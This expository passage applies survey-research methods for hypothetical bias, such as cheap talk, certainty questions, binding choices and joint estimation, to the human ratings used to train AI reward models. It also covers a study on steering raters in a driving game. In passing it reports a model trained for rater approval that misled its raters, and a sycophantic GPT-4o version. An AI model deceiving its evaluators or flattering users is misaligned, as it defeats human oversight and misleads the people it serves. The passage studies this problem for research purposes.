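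Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, lists eight estimates of how well cheap talk works in contingent valuation. It eliminated the bias in three, reduced the bias in three and made no difference in one. In the last, it overcorrected, so people stated less than they paid. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20% on average. If an ordinary survey gives values 58% too high, as the median in Atozou and colleagues' data suggests, taking off 20% still leaves them 26% too high.

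Researchers can also ask people to swear an oath to answer honestly. Loomis describes promising early results in contingent valuation, but the record in choice experiments is weaker. In a companion to their review of hypothetical bias, Haghani and colleagues collected 56 tests of ways to reduce it, five of which used an oath. The oath lowered willingness to pay in two tests, had no effect in two and had mixed results in one. None of the five included real choices for comparison, so where the oath had no effect, there may have been no bias to remove.

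A more specific method is to remind people of their budget, or of the option to buy nothing. When Ladenburg and Olsen repeated an opt-out reminder on every card, people became less willing to choose anything, but their trade-offs between features hardly changed. In a later study of unfamiliar foods, Alemu and Olsen compared the answers with real purchases and found that a repeated reminder also reduced or removed the bias in how much people valued particular features. Repetition may be important, since a single reminder in a survey on forest fires added nothing to the effect of cheap talk, and in another study that effect faded as people worked through the cards. A rater who reads the instructions once and then judges hundreds of pairs might also forget them.

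### How sure are you?

Researchers ask certainty questions after people have made a choice. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would pay $30 to clean up a lake. The researcher then asks those 60 how sure they are on a scale from 1 to 10, and 20 of them answer below 7. Counting those 20 as "no" lowers support from 60% to 40%.

Loomis found that recoding of this kind eliminated the bias in six of ten estimates, reduced it in two and overcorrected in two. That is a better record than cheap talk's, but the researcher has to choose the cutoff. A stricter cutoff always lowers support, so a researcher who already knows how many people really paid can often find one that gives the right answer. Without that information, the researcher can only report results for several cutoffs, as Loomis recommends.

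Certainty questions have sometimes backfired in choice experiments. Haghani and colleagues describe a flood protection study in which accounting for people's uncertainty raised their estimated willingness to pay, even though the estimate was probably already too high. They also cite evidence that irrelevant information can affect how certain people say they are.

Of the 56 tests, 11 combined survey answers with real choices. The other 45 tried to improve the answers themselves or adjust them afterwards. Haghani and colleagues' appendix gives these results for the 45:

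| Standard of comparison | Tests | Effective | Mixed | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or more realistic choices | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Another hypothetical survey | 29 | 17 | 8 | 4 |

The second row is weak evidence, because a method usually counts as effective there if it moves answers in the expected direction, even if it moves them too far. In a study of tree purchases, cheap talk made people less likely to say they would buy a tree, as intended, but also made them more sensitive to price than people who really paid. In another study, the original survey had no detectable bias in the value of an extra feature, but cheap talk and certainty questions pushed the estimates below the real ones.

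### Making one choice count

Researchers can also make one randomly drawn choice binding, as in the real version of the steak experiment. Marketers call their version of these surveys conjoint analysis. *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (Ding and colleagues, 2005) tested whether adding a binding choice to them would predict purchases better and give more accurate estimates of preferences.

Wlömert and Eggers (2016), in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, ran an unusually realistic test. Before a music streaming service launched, they gave each of 2,679 music consumers one of four surveys: an ordinary choice experiment, one with binding choices, one that asked after each choice whether the person would really buy the option they had picked, or one with both additions. Five months after the launch, they contacted the same people again to find out who had signed up.

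Binding choices and the second question each made the predictions more accurate. Using both did not improve accuracy further, but it gave the most realistic estimates of willingness to pay. This is encouraging for AI ratings, where binding choices are often impractical but a second question is easy to add.

Binding choices have a moderate benefit on average. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, pooled 134 results from 34 articles and found that binding choices raised the share of correct predictions by 12%. If that increase is relative, a survey that had predicted 50 out of 100 choices correctly would now predict 56. The benefit was larger when people had a higher chance of receiving what they chose.

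A developer could make some ratings binding, for instance by requiring a programmer to finish a task with the code she preferred. But nobody can make a rater follow a fitness plan for two months, and a rater can't resign from Ruth's job for her. Stakes also don't help with mistakes that raters can't detect. Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct verdicts, but a model trained to win their approval still misled them.

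### Combining a survey with a shop's records

The other 11 tests combined the two kinds of data in a single model, and all 11 counted as successes. The method, called joint estimation, assumes that people care about the same features in the same proportions in both settings, but the amount of noise and the overall willingness to buy can differ.

In the steak example, suppose that tenderness has a weight of 1 in the survey, each dollar of price subtracts 0.5, and the constant is 2. A shop has always sold the tender steak at $5 and the ordinary one at $4. Of its last 1,000 customers, 327 bought the tender steak, 254 bought the ordinary one and 419 bought neither. The owner wants to know what would happen if both cost $4.

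The shop's records can't answer this alone, because the prices have never changed. The survey covered many prices, but it predicts that only 27% of customers would buy neither steak at the current ones, when the true figure is 42%. So the researcher combines them:

1. At current prices, the survey gives the tender steak a lead of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so 62% of buyers should choose it. In the shop 56% do, which corresponds to a lead of 0.25.
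2. The shop's scale is therefore half the survey's, and the weights there are 0.5 for tenderness and 0.25 per dollar.
3. The constant that makes 42% of customers buy neither steak is 0.5.

With both steaks at $4, the predictions are:

| | Tender steak | Ordinary steak | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Survey and shop combined | 38% | 23% | 38% |

The tender steak is still more popular than the ordinary one, but the combined model predicts that the shop will sell a third fewer tender steaks than the survey suggested.

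The assumption about proportions may be wrong. If the shop has varied its prices and products enough, the researcher can estimate its weights separately and compare them. Suppose some steaks also have an animal-welfare label:

| | Survey weight | Shop weight | Shop ÷ survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenderness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each dollar of price | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Welfare label | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

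If the two settings differed only in noise, the three ratios would be equal apart from chance. To test this, the researcher fits the data twice, once with shared weights and a separate scale for each source, and once with separate weights. The second version always fits at least as well because it has two more numbers to adjust. The usual measure of the improvement is twice the difference in log-likelihood, which would exceed 5.99 only about 5% of the time if the weights were proportional. If the label fails the test, the researcher can give it a separate weight in each source and keep the other two weights shared.

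Joint estimation suits the common pattern in which survey trade-offs are close to real ones but the scale and constants differ. Its record of 11 successes and no failures may overstate how well it works, though, because researchers often judge the result against the same real choices they used to correct the survey. The method also needs data on real choices, which don't exist for many new products and public goods.

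### When behavior is the wrong standard

In one of the 11 studies, which was about tobacco, Buckell and Hess used real choices to correct the scale and constants in a model of smokers' survey answers. The correction substantially changed the forecasts, and it would probably help anyone who wants to predict cigarette sales. But some smokers buy cigarettes while wishing they didn't, and correcting their survey answers to match their purchases would remove the evidence of that wish.

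Suppose Nadia says in a survey that she likes to stop after 10 videos, but her video app's records show that she watches 14. A model calibrated to the records would likewise treat her answer as an underestimate and correct it to 14, including the 4 videos she watched on impulse. Similarly, if a developer had calibrated ratings to daily return visits in April 2025, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have looked even better.

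The statistical test detects that two sources disagree but doesn't show which one is wrong, so the researcher has to decide that on other grounds. One option is to calibrate to the most trustworthy behavior. Setting time limits and paying to keep them were also real choices in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Nadia's limits might be a better standard than her viewing time, though the researcher would still have to decide which of her choices count.

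Survey answers can also correct inferences from behavior. Meta, for example, surveyed Reels viewers and used their stated interests to improve a ranking that had relied on such inferences.

### What could work for AI ratings

Cheap talk and budget reminders mostly reduce how much people say they would pay, but overstatement largely cancels out when a rater compares two answers. A closer equivalent for raters might be a reminder about effort. For example, before comparing two fitness plans, a rater could read that the user has to follow one for eight weeks. Certainty questions would let a developer treat hesitant choices as ties, but they wouldn't correct choices that raters make confidently and users would reject.

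Other methods address problems that comparisons of AI answers do have:

| Method | Error it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or reword some pairs | Choices that depend on chance or wording | Paying twice for similar judgments |
| Let raters say that neither answer is useful | No information about whether the better answer is any good | An extra question, itself prone to hypothetical bias |
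| Have raters judge answers to their own requests | Guessing what somebody else wants | Less expert checking and more exposure to flattery |
| Ask again after the user has acted | Wrong predictions about how advice will turn out | Long delays and missing replies |
| Survey randomly chosen users as well as counting thumbs | Relying on the few people who press a button | Interruptions and low response rates |

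Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters some items again in a later session, rewording others, and randomizing the order. Repeating 5% of 40,000 pairs would add 2,000 judgments.

The results of repeated comparisons would help separate noise from taste. If Omar picks the cautious answer 90% of the time, two independent choices will match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If raters agree with themselves 82% of the time but with each other only 60% of the time, much of the disagreement between them probably reflects lasting differences, though raters who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are. But raters may differ in how they interpret the question rather than in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, so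 the developer would have to ask them what they meant.

A "Neither is useful" option could supply the level of reward that the Bradley–Terry formula leaves out. Suppose raters split 73 to 27 on each of two pairs of career lists, and a developer then asks them whether they would use the list they preferred. If 90% say yes for the first pair and 10% for the second, the preferred lists have rewards of about 2.2 and −2.2 compared with getting no answer.

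Asking this separately, after the comparison, probably helps. Hung, Liu and Brazell (2026) found in *A Comparison of Alternative Price Specifications in Conjoint Analysis* that shoppers considered their budget only when a second question asked whether they would really buy. InstructGPT's and NVIDIA's raters already gave judgments like this, but neither team trained its reward model on them.

Raters will probably say yes too often, as shoppers do. A developer could correct for this with joint estimation, estimating the trade-offs between features from ratings and the overall rate of acceptance from what users do, such as how often programmers keep the AI's code. But any faults in the behavioral data would then affect the estimate. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, how often programmers accepted code was unrelated to how well they did.

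Arena and PRISM let people judge answers to their own requests. The nearest survey method is to build the choices around something the respondent has done, such as yesterday's trip to work. This doesn't reliably make survey answers more accurate. In one study that Haghani and colleagues review, an ordinary survey understated the value of commuters' time, while a survey built around their real trips gave a value statistically indistinguishable from the real one. Another study found that referring to real trips lowered the estimate, which would increase the error if the estimate was already too low.

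**Delayed follow-up.** A developer could ask Ruth a month later whether she sent the letter and whether she is glad. Waiting until the user has acted provides new information as well as time to think, and the hindsight experiment with the televisions is the best evidence that this helps. Giving people only extra time before they answer is a weaker version of this method. In studies of vaccines, people who had a night to think gave values up to about 40% lower. But in a South African study of payments to improve hygiene, the answers of people with time to think were further from real behavior than those of people who answered immediately. Follow-up will also miss many users because they won't reply, and those who stopped using the assistant because of bad advice may be the hardest to reach.

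A survey of randomly chosen users would show whether answers that get hearts or a thumbs-up are also the ones people found useful. The best evidence for this is Meta's success with Reels. But random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample when few people respond, and Kuaishou's response rate was low.

Developers might also borrow a method called inferred valuation, which asks people what others would choose. Lusk and Norwood found that people said they would pay more for goods with a moral side, such as organic beef, than they thought others would. In a study of environmental donations, asking about the average person brought the answers closer to real donations, though a large gap remained. A rater who feels obliged to choose the answer with more warnings might admit that most users would choose the other one.

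### Changing the rater to fit the model

Training a reward model requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices. If people don't choose that way, the developer can change the assumption or try to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach with a simple driving game.

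Each move in the game subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. People learned these rules and then compared short clips of a car's route. Suppose the goal is 5 moves away. In one clip the car makes three moves, picks up a coin and ends up 6 moves from the goal. In the other it drives three moves straight towards the goal. The first car has scored −2 and the second −3, so a rater who counts the points in the clip prefers the first. But the second car can finish with 45 points and the first with 42, so a rater who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second.

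Developers usually assume that people count the points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to push people towards one rule or the other. They showed people the relevant number for each clip, trained them to work it out, or changed only the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

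| Intervention | People in each group | Moved choices towards counting points? | Moved choices towards judging decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes | Slightly, not significant |

Showing the number was only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate it wouldn't need raters. Training is practical but tiring. People who learned to judge decisions and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, which may be why their training had no detectable effect. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the effects were small and hard to control. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly shifted people towards another.

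Models trained on the influenced choices usually learned to play better. The main exception was training people to count points in the same game, which made the results worse. The groups were small and most significance tests compared individual judgments, so a few unusual people could have strongly affected the results. The results may also have little bearing on ordinary chatbot ratings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the rules mostly disappears when a rater judges a single answer, and they expect their methods to be more useful for tasks with many steps.

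One objection is that a developer who steers raters may change the preference they were supposed to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into a choice between two clips, not the values themselves. This is convincing for the game, because the researchers set the value of every coin and move in advance, so they could check whether the model had recovered it.

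It is less convincing for advice, where nobody has fixed the values and the rater may form them while answering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgments when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it better norms. Telling raters that their choices matter could therefore make them more careful but also less likely to choose as they would for themselves.

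No wording avoids the problem completely. If the question is "Which do you prefer?", each rater has to decide whether to judge by taste, accuracy or likely results. A more specific question makes the standard clear but limits what the ratings can show. If a developer asks which answer gives Ruth better advice, more raters may choose the cautious one. The developer would know what raters consider good advice, but would still have to ask Ruth whether she agrees.
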